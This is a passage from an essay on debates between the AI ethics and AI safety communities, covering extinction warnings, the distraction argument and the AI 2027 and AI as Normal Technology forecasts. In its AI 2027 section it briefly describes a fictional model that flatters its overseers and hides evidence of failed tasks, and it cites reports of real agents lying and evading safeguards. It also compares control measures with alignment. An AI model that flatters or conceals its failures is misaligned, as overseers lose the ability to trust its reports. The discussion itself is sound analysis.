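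They also objected to the institute's values. In a passage reproduced by Axbom (2023), they called it a longtermist organisation and linked it to a future in which "radically enhanced posthumans" colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people did not have.

Their remaining objection concerned power and corporate interest. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. It recommends that regulators focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell added that the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which had published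 the letter. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. The donation is a good reason to examine the letter carefully, but it doesn't show whether the letter was right.

None of these objections was a claim about when advanced AI would arrive. The four authors treated powerful digital minds as imaginary, so they had no median forecast to revise, though new evidence about what the systems could do might still have changed their minds.

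Other critics accepted most of the risks the letter listed but disagreed with it about the evidence. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on work were serious concerns, but "not in the way the letter implies".

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman and the heads of Microsoft and Google had not signed the pause letter.

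The sentence gave no date, no account of how extinction might happen and no remedy. Like the open letter of 2015, it was easy for people with different timelines to sign. Executives could also endorse the warning without promising to slow down, which gave critics a new reason to question their motives.

A reply published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), was mostly about timing. It argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and pointed out that the pandemic was continuing and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. It added that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

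The challenge to the executives was fair, and shorter forecasts have made it harder to answer. The argument about urgency is weaker, because urgency depends on how long prevention takes as well as on when the harm will arrive. A town that expects a flood in twenty years should start on its defences now if they will take fifteen years to build. Forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues also now expect AI to outperform human researchers within a year or so, which makes it much harder to dismiss the danger as distant.

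Critics often combined an objection about time with one about evidence. Two weeks before the statement, Hinton had been warning the public about advanced AI. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) replied that focusing on "long-term imagined risks" was a disservice to people whom AI was already harming. A shorter forecast would answer the objection that the risks are "long-term", but "imagined" is an objection to the evidence for them. They also warned readers to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science", which is boundary work in nearly Gieryn's terms. Their list of harms included AI's environmental impact, such as the estimated 360,000 gallons of water a medium-sized data centre used each day for cooling.

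Scientific American published a similar reply to the extinction statement. The reply listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers, and called these "the real threat" of AI.

### *Nature*'s editorial

*Nature*'s June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, mattered because scientists in every discipline read the journal. The editorial made two main objections to talk of AI doomsday. The first was that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

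Neither objection depends on a date, although the title contrasts tomorrow with today. The worry about a race could be justified even if the danger of extinction were real and close. Some people in the safety community had shared this worry, reportedly including the advisers to Open Philanthropy who kept their short timelines confidential in 2018.

The editorial's conclusion was more dismissive. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) quote its contrast between "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and serious discussion of "actual risks". That wording assumes that extinction is not an actual risk, which was the point in dispute. Price is a philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He and Connelly observed that the question had meanwhile reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, so officials were hearing about it while one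 of the world's leading scientific journals was publishing a call to stop talking about it.

| Criticism | Dates | Values | Evidence | Corporate interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stochastic Parrots* authors, 31 March | None | Longtermism; neglect of people harmed now | Digital minds are imaginary | Companies cause the harm |
| Mittelstadt and Wachter, 15 May | The risk is "long-term" | Disservice to people harmed now | The risk is "imagined" | None |
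| *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, 31 May | Other threats are more pressing | None | None | Executives do not act on their own warning |
| Nature, June | Only in the title | Too few kinds of people dominate the debate | Extinction is not an "actual" risk | Doomsday talk attracts investment and weakens regulation |

### The premises of the distraction argument

All these criticisms sit close to the distraction argument, but few critics stated it in full. Its steps are roughly these:

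1. AI systems already harm people, often those with the least power to resist.
2. Warnings of extinction attract an unusual amount of attention.
3. The attention, money and political effort available for the dangers of AI are limited, so one danger gains at the expense of another.
4. Warnings of extinction therefore leave less for present harms.
5. Present harms have the stronger claim, either because they are certain or because of who suffers them.
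6. People should therefore issue fewer such warnings, or none.

Both sides accept the first premise. Hinton, who thinks that losing control to smarter machines is the more serious threat, has also said that bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently. On the second premise, BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) objects that this kind of catastrophising "sells too well". It also suggests that the warnings could do damage by making problems such as misinformation and lost privacy look "trifling" in comparison. That could happen even if newspapers had unlimited space.

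The third premise is doubtful. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) points out that attention to one field can increase interest in the wider subject, and that some of this interest may reach the other field. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 30 on extinction and 70 on present harms. If the number on extinction rises to 60 and the total stays at 100, the number on present harms falls to 40. But if alarm about extinction raises the total to 140, the number on present harms rises to 80.

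Most of the disagreement about timelines and values concerns the fifth premise. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, any attention to that risk is wasted, but if she is wrong, losing some attention to other harms might be justified. A person could therefore accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion. Critics who prioritize present harms because they are certain should reconsider when forecast timelines shorten or an experiment demonstrates a danger, though those who do so because of who suffers have less reason to.

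Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks his own community made this disagreement worse by appealing to longtermism. He still accepts the longtermist argument but is less keen to use it publicly, because it is enough to say that people alive today might die within years. Talk of generations thousands of years away may even have made the problem seem less urgent. If timelines are short, much of the quarrel over longtermism makes no practical difference.

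Some differences in values remain between AI ethics and AI safety. Extinction would kill everyone, whereas discrimination falls mostly on particular groups, and some people give special weight to harms that are unjust as well as severe. Bender has argued that elites are unlikely to suffer harm from AI unless everyone else does first. This is a reason to ask why they prioritize extinction risk, though extinction would harm everyone else too.

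### What experiments on attention can show

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

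The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. This is strong evidence against the idea that the prospect of extinction makes other problems seem trivial, at least to ordinary readers. Häggström describes an earlier experiment, by Friedrich in 2023, in which reading about AI safety concerns increased support for dealing with the problems that AI ethics studies.

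Neither experiment shows what happens to funding or policy. Participants can say they are very worried about both extinction and discrimination, but a legislator with time for one bill has to choose between them. Newspapers may also drop a story about biased software to make room for one about extinction, and the experiments cannot detect this because the experimenters choose the headlines. Executives and officials, whose attention matters most, may react differently from the general public. Reading headlines once in a survey is also a weak substitute for months of coverage.

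According to Häggström, Erich Grunewald examined several measures of the attention and resources that AI ethics received after the two public warnings of 2023, and found that it had gained substantially over the rest of the year. Other events could explain the increase, since ChatGPT had made every question about AI more prominent, and nobody knows how much AI ethics would have gained without the warnings. Comparisons of funding have the same problem, because AI ethics and AI safety can both receive more money even if one receives less than it otherwise would have.

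The evidence therefore suggests that people can worry about both kinds of danger, but it does not settle whether governments and donors neglected one for the other.

### The safety side's counter-charge

Häggström found that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet came from the AI ethics community, though he had expected each community to accuse the other of stealing attention. The safety researchers he spoke to objected to being told that their subject was harmful and that they should stop discussing it, but they almost never objected to work on bias or privacy.

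They mainly accused critics of dismissing the danger without answering the arguments for it. In a public debate in June 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (no relation to Margaret Mitchell) called existential risk from AI "just science fiction". Häggström replied that the moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920, and GPT-4 in 2017. His examples show that a claim can sound like science fiction and still be true, but most science fiction never comes true, so they add little evidence that the danger is real.

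Some ethics researchers gave substantive reasons for disagreeing about which AI systems to fear. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that AI could cause millions of deaths, for instance if somebody connected it to nuclear weapons, but that a flawed and fairly unintelligent system is more likely to do so than a superintelligent one.

Another criticism concerns the history of the safety community. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they connect with eugenics. They argue that these movements drive the pursuit of AGI and that safety researchers share the same outlook. Häggström calls this "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton's remark about the greater threat without its last fourteen words, in which Hinton said that bias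 and discrimination needed urgent attention. An idea's disreputable origins can be a reason to look for hidden assumptions, but they cannot show that an AI system is controllable, and no forecast would settle the matter.

Safety researchers also question the standing of AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument" that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. An ethics researcher can reply that the problem may be the decision to use the system at all, which no change to the model will fix.

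Researchers in AI ethics also have reason to feel badly treated. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, record complaints that safety advocates dismissed their concerns as "pet issues" and ignored their expertise. Some of these researchers had faced penalties at work for speaking about the harms of algorithms, often at companies that now invest heavily in AI safety or at least claim to care about it. People who have lost jobs for speaking about present harms may well object loudly when those companies' executives announce that the real danger lies elsewhere. If so, the asymmetry Häggström noticed partly reflects which community had more power.

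### Whether there are two sides

Bristow and colleagues think the division into two camps is misleading. They describe both camps as stereotypes and list questions on which people don't split neatly between the two, such as whether companies benefit from talk of extinction, whether developers should release their models openly and whether intelligence can be measured. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype.

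The labels add to the confusion. "Near-term" suggests that discrimination will soon be over, and "long-term" suggests that nobody will lose control of an AI system for decades. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest caused by biased software is not a safety problem for the person arrested. Häggström proposed that people stop calling the problem "long-term" because in 2020 forecasters usually measured the time to transformative AI in decades, but by 2024 many measured it in single-digit years.

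Bristow and colleagues acknowledge real differences between AI ethics and AI safety. They regard the probability of uncontrollable AI as arguably one of the root disagreements, since people in AI ethics tend to think it negligible for the foreseeable future, which is partly a belief about timelines. They also find a difference in values that does not depend on this probability. AI safety research tends to be utilitarian, seeking the greatest benefit for the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, while AI ethics research gives priority to the people who bear the heaviest burdens or to reducing inequality. They find further differences in academic culture and in how much control people in the two fields think developers have over the technology's direction.

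The two groups often want similar things. Bristow and colleagues note that neither group trusts companies to regulate themselves and that both support many of the same policies. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued from the safety side that addressing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Noema rejected the extinction scenario but reached much the same practical conclusion. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Gebru and researchers at Google DeepMind signed the same statement about the harms of AI. Alondra Nelson, one of the statement's promoters, cited a working group's view that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention.

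### Who writes papers with whom

Public statements come from a few prominent people, but Roytburg and Miller's study covers thousands of less visible researchers. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 keywords associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, then used a language model to remove papers that matched a keyword but were about something else. They scored the remaining 6,442 papers from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety), based on the share of matching keywords that came from the safety list. This yielded 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

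They also report that a few people connect the two fields. In their summary, they attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

This is less striking than it sounds, because a few prolific authors connect most people in almost any scientific network. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the same 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Co-authorship distance is a better sign of separation, and it shows a real but modest gap. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five or fewer steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

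Co-authorship data cannot show why the gap exists. A researcher who studies deceptive behaviour in language models may never have written a paper with one who interviews people refused loans by an algorithm. The two may disagree about when AGI will arrive or whose suffering matters most, or they may agree about both but work in different departments, use different methods and apply for different grants. The data cannot distinguish these cases because Roytburg and Miller recorded what people published and with whom, but not what those people believed.

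Researchers could ask the same authors for their forecasts and priorities, then check which better predicted whom they worked with. They could also compare collaboration before and after 2023, when many people's timelines shortened. If forecast dates had been keeping the communities apart, the share of joint papers should have increased. The 83.1% figure combines papers from 2020 to 2025, so it cannot show such a change. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the distraction and scoping arguments underlie the separation, but they did not test this.

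### Training as a rival explanation

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of papers on AI ethics and AI safety. Its ethics collection contains all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety research has no equivalent conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how far each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and checked 272 of the scores themselves.

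They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field, 26 of them from ethics and six from safety. These counts support Häggström's impression that the open attacks come mostly from one side, but such attacks are rare in research papers. Another 59 papers seriously tried to bring the two fields' problems together, and 72 placed them side by side without much discussion.

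"Disengaged" is a harsh word for most of this research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. A paper on fairness in credit scoring has no particular reason to mention extinction. Specialisation probably explains far more of the 95.4% than hostility does.

The two literatures differ in method as well as subject. Only the ethics papers discuss designing systems together with the people they affect, and most methods for examining how neural networks work internally appear only in the safety papers. Technical work on making systems robust is the hardest to share between the fields, appearing in about a fifth of the disengaged papers but in none of the 59 that tried to connect the two.

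Among the ethics and safety papers that did engage with the other field, about three-quarters in each field questioned what tests of AI systems can establish. An ethics paper might object that a benchmark does not measure a model's effect on people. A safety paper might object that a method for detecting whether a model believes a statement detects something else, such as the word "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask, without answering, whether some of the tension between the fields comes more from researchers' different disciplines than from their moral views.

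*Studying People to Study AI* comes closer to an answer because it asked researchers directly. It surveyed 93 experts and compared the responses of technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative researchers. (Sociotechnical research studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.) The experts rated how likely and severe four possible harms were, including biased decisions, the loss of human skills and human extinction, and how soon each might occur. They then rated how useful different research methods would be for studying each harm.

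The disciplines largely agreed about the risks, except that governance researchers expected the harms sooner. But technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people directly, through interviews or experiments, than sociotechnical researchers did. The sociotechnical group rated such methods 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives, and the technical group's preference was 0.32 points smaller. Technical researchers also collaborated less with other disciplines.

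We would expect this if standards of evidence divide researchers who have similar timelines. Interviews with 17 of the experts suggest how this division arises. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another had avoided studies of people because colleagues would take her less seriously as a theorist. Cost matters too. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had needed $300,000 for a single study of how people interact with AI.

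The result is limited evidence. Most participants came through a conference intended to bring safety and ethics together, so the survey probably missed the people most hostile to the other side. The difference between the groups is small, and not all technical researchers belong to the safety community. The timing of a harm also had some influence on method, since participants saw less advantage in studying people for future harms, which have no victims to interview yet.

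In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) traces such disputes to an older philosophical disagreement between functionalism and constructivism. In her account, functionalists test a model as an isolated predictor and score its performance, while constructivists expect its meaning and values to depend on the people and institutions that use it. Two researchers who share a forecast could therefore still disagree about whether a chatbot's high test score shows that it is safe.

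Training can also shape the forecasts themselves. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the safety community produces and spreads its ideas. They identified four central activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another, and Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's moral convictions have fused with its claims to knowledge. Someone who enters the field through its careers advice may learn its timelines, priorities and preferred methods together. Researchers in AI ethics may acquire their distrust of forecasts in a similar way, but hardly anyone has done comparable fieldwork on them.

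## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two texts published twelve days apart in April 2025 became the best-known statements of the fast and slow views of AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its largest effects will take decades. The two groups later debated in public and wrote an article together, which showed where they still disagreed after careful discussion. Some of these disagreements were about dates, but most of the others were about what evidence justifies acting against a danger that nobody has yet observed.

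### A story about automated research

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, is a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. He and his co-authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next, and threw away many drafts before they found one plausible. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the race to build superintelligence continues and one that is more hopeful.

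AI 2027 follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, so a year's worth of progress takes eight months. OpenBrain uses the time saved to build a better model, which speeds up research again, and the scenario's short timeline depends on this loop. If later models made research three times and then ten times as fast (illustrative figures), the same progress would take four months and then about five weeks.

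In AI 2027, safety researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain train Agent-1 to be honest, but they cannot tell whether it is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things they can check. To know for certain, they would have to read the model's internal workings, and interpretability is not advanced enough. They look for bad behaviour instead, and find that the model flatters them and, in a few contrived demonstrations, hides evidence that it has failed at a task. AI 2027 therefore forecasts that AI companies will reach the dangerous period with suggestive experiments and no proof either way.

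### Invention, application and adoption

Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, where Sayash Kapoor was a doctoral candidate. Their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, had criticised the 2023 pause letter, and they later renamed it after the new essay. They meant "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

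The main distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* is between AI methods, AI applications and the adoption of those applications, which advance at different speeds. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided adoption into early adoption and adaptation, and gave an example of each stage. Researchers develop language models (the method), and a company builds a code editor around one (the application). Individuals then use the editor to make simple apps (early adoption), and eventually people reorganise around the technology, perhaps by having software made for each user (adaptation). A breakthrough in methods does little to speed up adaptation, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly.

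Safety concerns also slow adoption. Hospitals that used one company's tool for predicting sepsis found that it missed two-thirds of cases, although it had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. Experiences like this make institutions cautious, and regulators often require caution.

This explains why Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard a sudden advance in AI as evidence against their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they wrote that they expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing fast. They also doubted that self-improving AI would become superintelligent, since the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems. But they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did learn to improve itself.

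The two groups disagreed even about how quickly people were already adopting AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander and his colleagues cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Alexander and his colleagues replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official can get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

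### Which safety work each side would support

Both groups take safety research seriously, but they would fund different kinds. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer control, meaning measures that limit the damage an AI system can do whether or not it is aligned with its users' aims. Operators can audit a system before they deploy it, monitor it while it runs and give it no more access than it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor think control is possible without solving alignment and does not look especially hard.

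"AI as Normal Technology" argues that alignment has made language models less offensive and more useful but cannot prevent misuse. A model that writes emails rarely has enough context to determine whether a message is part of a fraud, and giving it access to more personal data would create new security risks. The paper favors improving the filters and browsers that protect the recipient instead.

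Alexander and his colleagues agree that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, because it buys time, but they think it will fail against much more capable AI. In their comparison with espionage, good passwords will stop an ordinary criminal, but an intelligence agency also has to make sure its own staff are not working for the enemy, because no computer security is good enough to make their loyalty irrelevant.

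| Kind of work | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning much more capable systems | Essential, because other controls will eventually fail | Helpful, but other controls can manage the risk |
| Monitoring and limiting AI that may be misaligned | Valuable early on, to buy time | A main line of defence |
| Strengthening email filters, hospitals and other targets | Adequate against ordinary attackers only | A main line of defence |
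| Writing detailed scenarios of superintelligence | Needed so that society can prepare | Meaningful only to people who already expect it |

Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to restrictions on AI itself. In an interview quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that safety does not require extraordinary steps such as pausing AI or banning open models. He and Kapoor returned to the point in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but thought AI's new and unpredictable dangers might justify preventing companies from selling some models.

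*AI as Normal Technology* argued that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was possible, at great cost, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and openly available models were only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, governments would have to control more and more of what people could publish. The paper recommended investing in resilience instead, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids use. It acknowledged that the American government had so far been bad at this.

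*AI as Normal Technology* makes a case for resilience that does not depend on slow adoption, because criminals can use AI to attack a hospital even if the hospital has not reorganised to use AI itself. The case can therefore appeal to people with much shorter timelines. Someone's timelines are a poor guide to whether they support strict limits on who can have powerful models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took very rapid progress seriously in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* but still thought that such limits would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

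### What they agreed on in November 2025

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint article, published on 12 November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points on which both teams agreed.

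The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, cooperate and act on its own at least as well as the best humans, and can do almost everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both teams think that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the world will not be normal at all if it arrives within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept the most important conditional in the argument for short timelines, but they doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory because they think it would have to learn through long contact with the real world.

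Both teams expected AI to match human experts on most existing tests within a few years, but thought it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They agreed that alignment was unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. They also wanted outside audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and monitoring to detect any company trying to automate its research in secret.

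These proposals cover much of what the safety community was asking for, and two prominent sceptics about superintelligence endorsed them without changing their forecasts. But it is easiest to agree on measures that require little sacrifice. The article does not say what a government should do if its auditors find something alarming, and by May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on the measures that everyone supported.

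One of the shared predictions has already failed. Kapoor and colleagues expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is a special case because it needs no laboratory and its results can be easy to check, but both teams underestimated how quickly AI would do original research in at least one field.

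### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities

The disagreement about evidence predates both texts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should ignore figures such as "a 10% chance of extinction". They accepted that such forecasting could continue as an academic activity and that companies might find it useful. But they argued that a government that limits people's freedom has to justify doing so to those who reasonably disagree, and they thought nobody could justify these numbers.

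They considered three ways to defend a probability:

- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Nothing resembles extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these reveal nothing about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.
- **A reliable theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Models of AI that start from the computing power of the human brain rest on much weaker assumptions, and they do not address loss of control at all.
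- **Personal judgement.** Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster is guessing. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, generalists with proven records on short-range questions. A fairly worried expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor found the forecasters' written reasons most telling, because these were mostly speculation and did not rest on quantitative models.

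Narayanan and Kapoor used a calculation to argue that a good record on other questions is little evidence that a forecaster can judge very small risks. They imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of at least 10,000. On other questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their forecasts differ in only about one case in a hundred, and then only slightly. The average difference in their logarithmic scores, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is about 0.0001 points. Luck moves the scores by far more than that, so it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

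That figure depends on the set-up, however. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1% were correct, at least one of the events would happen about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so when none does, we have good reason to think the forecaster exaggerates. A forecasting record can therefore reveal exaggeration if the questions are all about rare events. But nobody can collect 300 events resembling a loss of control over AI, so the lack of past cases is still the more basic problem.

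Narayanan and Kapoor also gave reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. They argued that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that in the safety community a high estimate can signal commitment. They did not examine the reasons for underestimating the risk in the same detail, because they thought the burden of proof lay with people who wanted restrictions. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident, as Narayanan and Kapoor were, that restricting AI would probably increase the risk.

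Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, so they do not reject timelines entirely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people collectively gave a 96% chance of "human–machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They wrote that if they believed this, they would agree that managing the transition to AGI should be a global priority. But they accepted the 96% only for the question as Metaculus defined it, which was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They did not think that passing exams showed that a machine could replace workers. A forecast could therefore change their minds about priorities if it concerned a milestone they considered meaningful.

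### Two answers to the demand for proof

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further investigation might show that it is zero. They put catastrophic misalignment in that category and nuclear war outside it. Alexander and his colleagues dispute this distinction, arguing that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Estimates for AI are much further apart. Alexander and his colleagues accept that the AI case is harder, but they regard the difference as one of degree.

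They also compared AI with the first weeks of COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the growth in cases and predicted a global pandemic, while others noted that this required unproven assumptions and that disasters are rare. The first group was right, but one success does not show that extrapolation usually works, and the reply itself mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. Their stronger point is that being very unsure whether something is safe does not justify acting as if it is.

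Ajeya Cotra was more sympathetic, although she strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger of AI and her biological-anchors model relies on the kind of comparison with the brain that they criticised. In *Science and speculation*, published on 1 May, Cotra (2026) defended the standards behind their argument. She compared science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true. Strict rules make both institutions slow, but they let people with different starting assumptions agree on a result and offer some protection against bias. She thought that if governments began making policy on weaker evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well.

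Waiting for scientific consensus can cause long delays. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. His argument was speculative but right, and scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. Cotra thinks a similar delay over AI has "a serious chance of getting us killed".

Her example is an experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which randomly allowed or forbade software developers to use AI on their tasks. The tools of early 2025 seemed to make the developers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, some participants dropped out and others changed which tasks they worked on, because they did not want to do their normal work without AI. By the time the researchers had one reliable answer, the technology had changed and the method no longer worked.

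Cotra wants to keep the standards. She expects evidence about AI to remain much weaker than the evidence on tobacco or climate change, but she thinks scientists could still agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time. Researchers can now study thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards, whereas fifteen years ago they could only speculate. A reader asked her how likely such agreement was, and her essay gives no figure.

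Cotra is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on method than their forecasts suggest, since all three want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should avoid restrictions and keep building resilience if the evidence remains inconclusive. Cotra fears that the evidence may still be inconclusive when the danger arrives. How long society can safely wait for evidence depends on the timeline, so the same standard of proof can seem sensible or reckless depending on a person's forecast.

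### Later dates, then earlier ones

*AI 2027* attracted attention immediately. By 15 April 2025, the day *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, the legal and security site Lawfare had released an interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*. The scenario's title led many people to think that all its authors expected AGI in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, all three authors whose forecasts appear in the joint article had later medians for strong AGI, and by November these had moved later still.

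| Author | Median for strong AGI, April 2025 | Median, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

The joint article attributes the changes to events since publication and to improvements in the authors' forecasting model. A scenario can also reasonably be set earlier than the median forecast. Someone might think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year and still put the chance of AGI by then below 50%. The later dates still drew ridicule, which the year in the title made easy. Forecasters who publish a specific year and then revise it can look less reliable than people who never gave one, even if they are doing what good forecasters should.

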